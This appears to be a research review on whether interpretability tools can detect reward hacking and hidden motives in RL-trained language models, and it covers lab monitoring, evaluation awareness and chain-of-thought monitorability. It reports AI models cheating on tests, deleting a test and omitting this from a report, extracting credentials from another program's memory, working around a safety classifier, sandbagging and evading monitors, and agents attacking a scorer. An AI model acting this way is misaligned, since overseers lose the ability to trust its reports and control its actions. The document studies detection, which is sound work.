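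One experiment compared two copies of a model from the o3-mini family. Both were trained with RL on programming tasks, but one had a grader that didn't detect when the model changed the tests. By the end of training, that copy tried to cheat about 80% of the time, while the copy with a strict grader almost never did. Both scored zero on the main test for misalignment. On other tests, the cheating copy more often claimed to have answers that required tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of its task.

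Nobody planted those last two habits. To study them from the inside, however, the researchers used a GPT-4o model that they had fine-tuned on 6,000 written examples of cheating. In that model, the toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest examples, and steering with a feature for deception increased false claims about tools. The researchers therefore used the dictionary to explain a supervised imitation of the more natural misalignment that RL had produced.

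Researchers have looked inside a few models that did learn to cheat through RL. Wu and Tang's shortcut direction still picked out cheating after RL. The LessWrong post *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes an experiment with a bug planted in the program that graded a very small Qwen model's arithmetic. Probes detected the resulting cheating almost perfectly, but so did simple checks of the output, such as searching for particular strings. The model learned only crude tricks, so the experiment couldn't test whether probes would catch subtler ones.

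Other papers use more convenient models. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) combines dictionaries with linear classifiers to estimate whether a model, as it writes, is cheating, but the model learned to cheat through supervised fine-tuning on examples. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) is closer to ordinary use because it fits steering vectors to a model's own cheating in agentic coding. The researchers had few examples of this cheating because they were hard to collect, and they studied one model in one main environment.

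These results suggest that RL doesn't make cheating especially hard to detect. But they don't show that anyone can read the motive behind it, since different motives can lead to the same cheating.

### Why narrow fine-tuning is easy to detect

Planted objectives may also be easier to find than natural ones for a reason unrelated to the tools. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and others, 2025) found that fine-tuning on one subject affects a model's activations even on text about something else.

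Their method compares the model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 random web texts. For each of the first five token positions j, they compute

δ_j = mean of (x_j after − x_j before)

where x_j is the activation at a middle layer. They then find out what the average difference δ_j means in two ways. They insert it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word and see which words the model predicts, or they add it to the activations while the model answers ordinary questions.

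In one case, a Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. The average difference gave words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added this difference during a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model mentioned a cozy cat coffee.

An automated investigator with this information correctly identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An investigator without it was right for only 39%, although it could send ten times as many prompts. An investigator that sent no prompts of its own and used only the activation differences and sample answers was right for 82%.

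Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, the model can reduce its loss by making baking words a little more likely everywhere. Training doesn't teach it when baking is relevant, because every document is about baking. Their experiments support this explanation. When they replaced the activations along the average difference with those of the original model, predictions of the fine-tuning text got worse in all three models they tested, while predictions of ordinary web text improved in two of them.

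The traces also become weaker when the training data is more varied. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten training documents reduced them substantially. When there were as many web texts as training documents, no investigator averaged more than 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, where 2 means getting the general subject right. Some models also learned the planted facts less well with the extra text, so the traces may be weaker partly because the objective itself was weaker.

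Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, looked for the same kind of change with a modified crosscoder. An ordinary crosscoder can miss a small change because it is trained to reconstruct whole activations. Suppose an activation is (10, 0) before fine-tuning and (10, 1) after it. A crosscoder that reconstructs both as (10, 0) misses only 0.5% of their combined squared length, but it misses everything that fine-tuning changed. Delta-Crosscoder adds a second error term:

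‖(x_B − x_A) − (x̂_B − x̂_A)‖²

In the example, this term is 1 until the crosscoder learns a feature for the change. Features reserved for what the models share can't reduce it. The training data also includes each model's own responses to general prompts, which makes the differences between the models easier to see.

For each of ten fine-tuned models, Kassem and colleagues ranked the unshared features by how much longer their direction was in the fine-tuned model, and examined only the top three. Across the models, these included a feature for a toxic persona, one for abortion policy in a model with false beliefs on that subject, and one for cats and numbers in the cat-loving model. Steering with such features changed the trained behaviour.

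By default, the crosscoder's training data included the fine-tuning data where it was available, though leaving it out didn't change the results much. The more serious limitation is that all ten models were made with the same kinds of narrow training that Minder and colleagues studied. Delta-Crosscoder did about as well on these models as their simpler method, so its success doesn't show that it would find a motive after broad training.

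### Whether this carries over to broad RL

Long RL on mathematics, coding, web browsing and conversation would change many things at once. Suppose it adds 100 changes of equal size to the average activation, in unrelated directions, and one of them is a new motive. The average difference is the sum of these changes and is ten times as long as any one of them, so its cosine similarity with the motive's direction is only 0.1. It would be 1 after narrow training that made only that change. A motive that is active only in certain situations, such as when the model sees a grader's code, might add nothing to the average on random web text.

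Ordinary chat training is a partial test because it is broad, though usually not mainly RL. Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace of it. Training on a specialised but more realistic subject left weaker, partly detectable traces. A narrow objective stayed readable even when they compared the final model with its base, which meant the comparison included all of the chat training. A late, narrow round of training may therefore be easy to find on top of a broad one, but this wouldn't help find a motive that developed during the broad one.

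Researchers can still find particular changes after broad training if they know where to look. In *SAE on activation differences*, researchers trained a dictionary directly on the differences between Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They found features for playing a role and for expressing uncertainty by writing prompts that call for each behaviour. One of them wrote in a reply to a comment that the base and chat models differ in too many ways and that checkpoints closer together would work better. A developer could save checkpoints throughout RL and compare those just before and after a suspicious change in behaviour, though the model would still have learned other things between them.

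Harmless training can also look like harmful training. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) measured how fine-tuning moved four models along seven fixed directions for traits such as honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy, which were taken from each model before fine-tuning. Its monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones on three sets of training data that it hadn't seen.

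In Llama and Gemma, training on ordinary school mathematics moved the model in nearly the same overall direction as training on bad medical advice, but not as far. The difference in distance helps tell the two apart after short runs that train a small addition to the weights. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights, the distance reached its maximum within ten steps and no longer showed how far misalignment had progressed. Long RL could move a model far for harmless reasons, so a monitor that depends on distance might constantly raise false alarms unless it was recalibrated.

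RL training does not always leave weak traces. The RL run that Shportko and colleagues studied taught one narrow skill, calling tools in a fixed format, and a single crosscoder feature largely controlled that skill. The breadth of the training may matter more than whether it uses rewards or examples.

### Sorting the evidence by how the motive got there

The table groups the main experiments by the kind of training that produced the behaviour.

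| Training that produced the behaviour | Study | Evidence from inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on documents or conversations, then supervised or preference training to hide it | Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues | Internal tools helped on the easiest models and hurt on those trained with KTO |
| Supervised, on narrow data | Minder and colleagues | Investigators identified the broad purpose for 91% of models |
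| Supervised, on narrow data | Kassem and colleagues | The top three features included ones that control the behaviour |
| Supervised, on incorrect answers or examples of cheating | Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o | A base-model feature tracked misalignment |
| Documents, then preference training | Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues | A base-model feature tracked the behaviour, but nobody ran a blind audit |
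| Documents, then supervised fine-tuning and RL | Marks and others (2025) | Three of four teams succeeded, some with the help of dictionaries |
| RL with a grader that rewarded wrong answers or missed cheating | Wang and colleagues, o3-mini | Only behaviour and written reasoning |
| RL with tests the model could overwrite | Wu and Tang | An old probe direction still detected cheating |
| RL with a bug in the grader | *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* | Probes worked, but no better than checking the output |

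The strongest results about finding an unknown objective come from supervised training, or from RL that followed a written description of the objective. The experiments that used only RL tested whether a probe could detect a behaviour the researchers already knew about. None of these studies installs the same objective by supervised training and by RL and compares how easily investigators find it.

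Two of these experiments come close to comparing fine-tuning with RL on the same model. Wang and colleagues produced similar behaviour by fine-tuning GPT-4o and by RL on o3-mini, but those are different models, and the dictionary fitted only one of them. In the replication of the 2025 audit, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues compared two ways of training the same model. They scored its own answers by how many biases each exploited, then either fine-tuned it on the high-scoring answers or used DPO, a preference method, to make it favour the best over the worst. Only the DPO model also exploited biases that the researchers had left out of this stage. Learning from comparisons may therefore produce a more general objective than imitation. But DPO isn't quite RL, because it learns from fixed pairs, and the researchers didn't test which model was easier to audit.

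So the claim that RL makes motives harder to read is plausible but untested. The success rates for planted objectives are probably too optimistic a guide to broad RL, since many of those models had narrow training and some auditors had tools fitted to the training documents. But that isn't evidence that training on rewards itself makes motives harder to read. AuditBench suggests that training a model to conceal its behaviour matters a great deal, and Minder's results suggest the same about the breadth of training. Supervised training can be broad and can teach concealment too. Training pressure on the tool that reads a model could also make any of these results less reliable.

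A direct experiment would start with one chat model and a set of coding tasks. Researchers would train one copy by RL, with tests it can cheat, until it cheats in 80% of attempts. They would fine-tune a second copy on the first copy's transcripts until it cheats just as often on new tasks. Two more copies would serve as controls, one trained by RL with tests it can't cheat and the other trained to imitate that one.

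They would then repeat the experiment with the coding tasks as a small part of a much wider mixture, to separate the effect of RL from the effect of breadth. They would also need to check that the two cheating copies behave alike in situations where different motives would lead to different actions, such as when nobody is scoring the work. If the copies behave differently there, RL and imitation have produced different motives, and the experiment can't show which method makes the same motive harder to find.

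Investigators who don't know which copy is which would audit all of them with the same tools, while a separate group would see only transcripts. The score should include both correct answers about the cheating copies and false accusations against the honest ones. To tell a success rate of 50% from one of 30% by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 90 independent audits for each method. Those audits would have to cover many models, because one model's quirks would affect every audit of it. Using the same set of objectives for both methods would reduce the number of audits somewhat.

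If investigators did equally badly on the RL and imitation copies after broad training, the breadth of the training would be the main obstacle, and better ways of comparing nearby checkpoints might help. If they did clearly worse on the RL copies even when both kinds of copy behaved alike, that would be the first direct evidence that rewards produce motives that are harder to read.

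## What laboratories report about reading their own frontier models

Even the most realistic models in the last section had gone through only short or narrow RL. Laboratories have models that went through long RL on many kinds of task, and some now publish what they find when they try to read those models. The laboratories choose what to publish, and outsiders can rarely repeat the work because they don't have the weights.

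A laboratory can read a model's activations or its chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before it answers or acts. The two don't always match, because a model might represent a plan that it never writes down. Its written reasoning could also become less informative while a probe of its activations works as well as before.

### Which readers Anthropic used

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers a model that the company gave only to selected partners because of its skill at hacking. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety.) The researchers had several tools for reading its activations:

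| Reader | How Anthropic built it |
|---|---|
| Dictionary | Trained on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, at one snapshot from post-training |
| Emotion vectors | Taken from activations on stories about characters who feel each emotion |
| Persona vectors | Taken from activations on the answers of models prompted to adopt different personalities |
| Activation verbalizer | An earlier version of Mythos Preview, trained to describe single activations in words |

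The activation verbalizer seems to be the part of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders that produces descriptions, and Anthropic treats those descriptions with the same caution.

Anthropic ran these analyses on several early versions of the model and warns that the final version may behave differently. It doesn't mention refitting the dictionary for each version. If Anthropic used the same dictionary throughout, this was frozen transfer between stages of post-training, which is what people would want to do if pretraining were capped. But Anthropic gives no reconstruction scores for the different versions, so outsiders can't tell how well the dictionary fitted them.

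Anthropic experimented with dictionary features and an early form of the verbalizer on Claude Opus 4.6, its previous frontier model. With Mythos Preview, it used features to monitor post-training on a large scale for the first time.

### Monitoring features during post-training

For this monitoring, Anthropic chose features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress. It regularly sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged any in which a feature's highest activity was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. With 20 unrelated features, about 18% of ordinary transcripts would get at least one flag, so a Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. Anthropic discarded groups where, for example, the model being trained was only reading about the concept, and people reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

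In one transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation became active while the model searched for files containing the grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, the model had to delete some files, but a bug in the task left it without a tool to do so. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing became active. Emptying them was a valid solution, so the feature's label makes the episode sound much worse than it was. Anthropic still saw a risk in rewarding this behavior, because the model seemed to represent what it was doing as wrong and might learn to ignore other restrictions.

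Anthropic says it never used feature activity as a direct training signal. Doing so could have taught the model to misbehave in ways the dictionary misses. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems that the monitoring revealed, but repairing a faulty task is much less likely to have that effect.

### Recognising an action without knowing its motive

In one session, a user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model didn't have the credentials. It searched for them and tried to extract them from another running program's memory. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active, as were features for persisting after a failure and trying a fallback. Anthropic speculates that the model's desire to finish the user's task outweighed its assessment of the risk. Neither the dictionary nor the verbalizer gave clear evidence that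 the model considered the search wrong.

In another session, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed with the block, then planned a version that let the user add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, although the text mentioned none of these. But the verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. A researcher might have called the workaround deceit based on the dictionary alone, or a misunderstanding based on the verbalizer alone.

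The motive was clearer in a case where the model also wrote it down. While debugging, an early version saw the answer to its task in the results of a database search. It submitted that answer and deliberately widened the margin of error, writing in its reasoning that the range shouldn't look implausibly tight. Features for avoiding suspicion were active, but the text already showed the same motive. The dictionary was more useful for checking whether the model had looked for the answer on purpose. No worrying feature was active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident.

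Anthropic also tested which internal states make a model more likely to take destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. The researchers cut real transcripts off just before such an action and steered the model as it continued. Steering towards peaceful or relaxed states made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect.

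A feature for unsafe and risky code was even harder to interpret. In the credentials case, suppressing it made the model use ordinary methods. Strengthening it also reduced the search, because the model declared the task unsafe and refused. In other settings, strengthening similar features moderately made bad behaviour more common, but strengthening them further made it less common. High activity in such a feature could therefore mean that the model is about to misbehave or about to stop.

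### Comparing the base model with the final one

Anthropic also examined whether bad behaviour came from post-training. It took transcripts in which a post-trained version had misbehaved, cut them off just before the misbehaviour, and had both the base model and the final model continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and exceeded its instructions more often than the base model, but was slightly less likely to deceive or take destructive actions.

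Many of the behaviours were therefore already present in the base model, at least when it continued another model's transcript. Anthropic points out that the transcript may contain hints of misbehaviour that the base model merely continues, and that it is hard to define how a base model naturally behaves in agentic work. The choice of transcripts also biases the comparison towards showing more misbehaviour after post-training, because they all came from situations where a post-trained version had misbehaved. This may partly explain the increases, but it makes the decrease in deception more convincing.

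The researchers then looked for internal changes that would explain the differences, with little success. Emotion vectors were about as active in the base model as in the final one, while persona vectors related to rigour had become more active. But the effect of individual features on behaviour often changed during post-training, and the researchers found no clear relationship between a feature's effect and how much its activity had changed. These findings match the smaller studies in which a direction survived training but the model used it differently afterwards, and they are a serious problem for frozen tools.

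A text search of the training data sometimes worked better. Anthropic searched for key phrases or commands from the bad behaviour and found training examples that had specifically reinforced it. Anthropic suspects that at least some of the changes came from such examples and not from a more general internal mechanism. This would fit the idea of a kludge of narrow habits. But a text search finds repeated commands more easily than general motives, so it may favour that explanation.

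### Awareness of tests and graders

Many of the experiments so far check what internal tools seem to show against how the model behaves in tests. This works less well if the model detects that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness increased during RL aimed at capabilities.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a bad motive, and that a model with the motive misbehaves half the time when it doesn't recognise a situation as a test, and never when it does. A model without the motive never misbehaves. If the model can't recognise tests, ten clean results reduce the chance of a bad motive to about 0.01%. If it recognises 90% of them, a model with the motive misbehaves in only one test in 20, and ten clean results only reduce the chance to about 6%.

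For Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for awareness in both the text and the activations. It removed test scenarios that mentioned evaluation and applied the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns. The results were:

- 83.0% of turns had no sign of awareness.
- 9.4% were ambiguous.
- 7.6% showed awareness, and in most of these the model didn't mention it.

A model that recognises a test just once can change its behaviour for the rest of the conversation. Unspoken awareness of being tested appeared at least once in about 29% of conversations. In 465 coding sessions from ordinary internal use, the verbalizer found it in only seven of about 2,700 turns. This suggests that the verbalizer doesn't report test awareness indiscriminately, although Anthropic notes that false alarms might be more common in real situations where more is at stake.

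Anthropic also built a linear probe for evaluation awareness, but it was noisy and only weakly correlated with judgements based on the verbalizer. The two methods sometimes flagged the same transcript, which makes those cases more credible. When they disagreed, it's unclear which was right.

To see whether awareness affected behaviour, the researchers subtracted directions related to it from an early version's activations. The model mentioned tests less often and cooperated more with misuse. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were small, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. This is fairly reassuring about that version, but the result may not hold for later checkpoints because the effect of other features changed during post-training.

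Later models show the same problem. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 often reasons about evaluation and grading, sometimes without mentioning it, and that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being evaluated much more often than earlier models did. The released models being compared differ in more than the amount of RL.

The internal readings are also open to criticism. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, argues that the card underestimates the model's evaluation awareness. It adds that most of the evaluators are from the same model family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. This second concern also applies to Mythos Preview, since Claude models sorted its flagged transcripts and the verbalizer was an earlier version of the model.

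Awareness of a grader is closer to the motives people expect from RL. In one training task, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention this in its final report. According to the prompt, most of the reward came from making the tests pass, but the model never wrote about grading. The verbalizer found thoughts about a grader at about 10% of the tokens, including a worry about a penalty for deleting tests.

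The dictionary had active features for knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic suspects that the dictionary was too small to have learned one. So even a dictionary fitted during post-training lacked the feature that someone looking for score-chasing would most want. Anthropic also didn't test whether these thoughts affected what the model did, and a model can represent that its work will be graded without being motivated by the grade.

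### Concepts a model is ready to express

Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and others at Anthropic introduced a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). It finds concepts that a model could put into words but may not. Its name comes from the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures an activation's effect on what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts, to identify the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize".

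Such a tool could help find unspoken thoughts about graders, since "grader" is an ordinary word. It seems less suited to a motive that has no good name, or one that affects the model's actions but that the model cannot report. The lens also depends on how the rest of the model turns an activation into text, so a developer would probably have to recompute it after more RL. Outsiders can try the method, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

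### Astra's written reasoning

OpenAI has reported a decline in the other kind of evidence, written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, says the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in tests undetected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting the monitors.

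OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from adversarial tests, in which it told the model to hide. It found no evidence that Astra conceals messages in ordinary-looking text. But *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes Astra's system card as reporting that scores on the standard monitorability evaluations also fell. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting that monitorability was lower at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning probably doesn't fully explain the decline. According to the trade publication Forkast, the score for controlling the chain of thought rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

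Lower monitorability also makes good behaviour harder to confirm. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI treats this as evidence of better alignment, and it may be. But Astra would also get half as many flags if both models misbehaved equally often and the monitor caught, for example, 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's. Monitors also see a model's actions, so the true effect of lower monitorability may be much smaller, but it's impossible to tell from the flags alone whether Astra behaves better or is harder to read.

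OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). If a grader saw the reasoning and lowered the score whenever it mentioned cheating, a model could score higher by cheating without mentioning it. Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes that incentive, but RL still changes the model's written reasoning. When an attempt succeeds, the update can make its reasoning more likely along with its answer, so a terse or cryptic style that tends to accompany success could spread even if no grader reads it.

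RL isn't the only possible cause of Astra's decline in monitorability. OpenAI says it also changed the pretraining data, the grading during RL and the training against jailbreaks. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers more than once and so can do more computation before writing each token. However, Fortune writes that several safety experts worried mainly about the precedent, not necessarily about Astra's own reasoning. To isolate the effect of RL, OpenAI would have to measure monitorability at saved checkpoints from one run, with the architecture and output length held constant.

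None of this shows that Astra's activations have become harder to read. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond the chain of thought, which makes internal tools more important.

### Inferring a motive after an incident

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to infer the motives of real agents after the attack on Hugging Face that preceded OpenAI's pause in RL. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought, and the agents' messages to each other. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding how the automated scorer worked rather than by stealing answers.

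The most direct evidence comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read their transcripts and label their apparent reasons for joining. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
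| Helping other agents | 21 |

Almost every agent was interested in the scorer, but almost as many were interested in solutions or earlier attempts. The conclusion about the primary motive depends partly on a second classification, in which about 60% of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. METR thinks these motives were often hard to separate, since earlier attempts could also reveal how the scorer worked. It also had other reasons for its conclusion. For example, many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, so an answer key would have been of little use to them.

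METR acknowledges that some of this evidence is weak. It didn't have time to check the labels carefully, and it found that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that it gave a misleading analysis. Even if the labels were perfect, the 60% figure would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with a sample of 100, and probably more because the agents influenced each other.

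The agents wrote about the scorer again and again, which is good evidence that they cared about it. The evidence for why they cared is weaker. An agent that wants reward for its own sake would study the scorer, but so would one with a narrow habit of looking for ways to pass impossible tests. Some agents also expressed a wish to help others even if it hurt their own chances, which doesn't fit a simple desire for a high score. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this, but METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

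METR had already called for investigations that would answer that question. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants to know, among other things, whether bad behaviour can be traced to particular RL runs. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. In this case, the outside researchers couldn't put new questions to the main model involved. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and closed it to its own researchers too.
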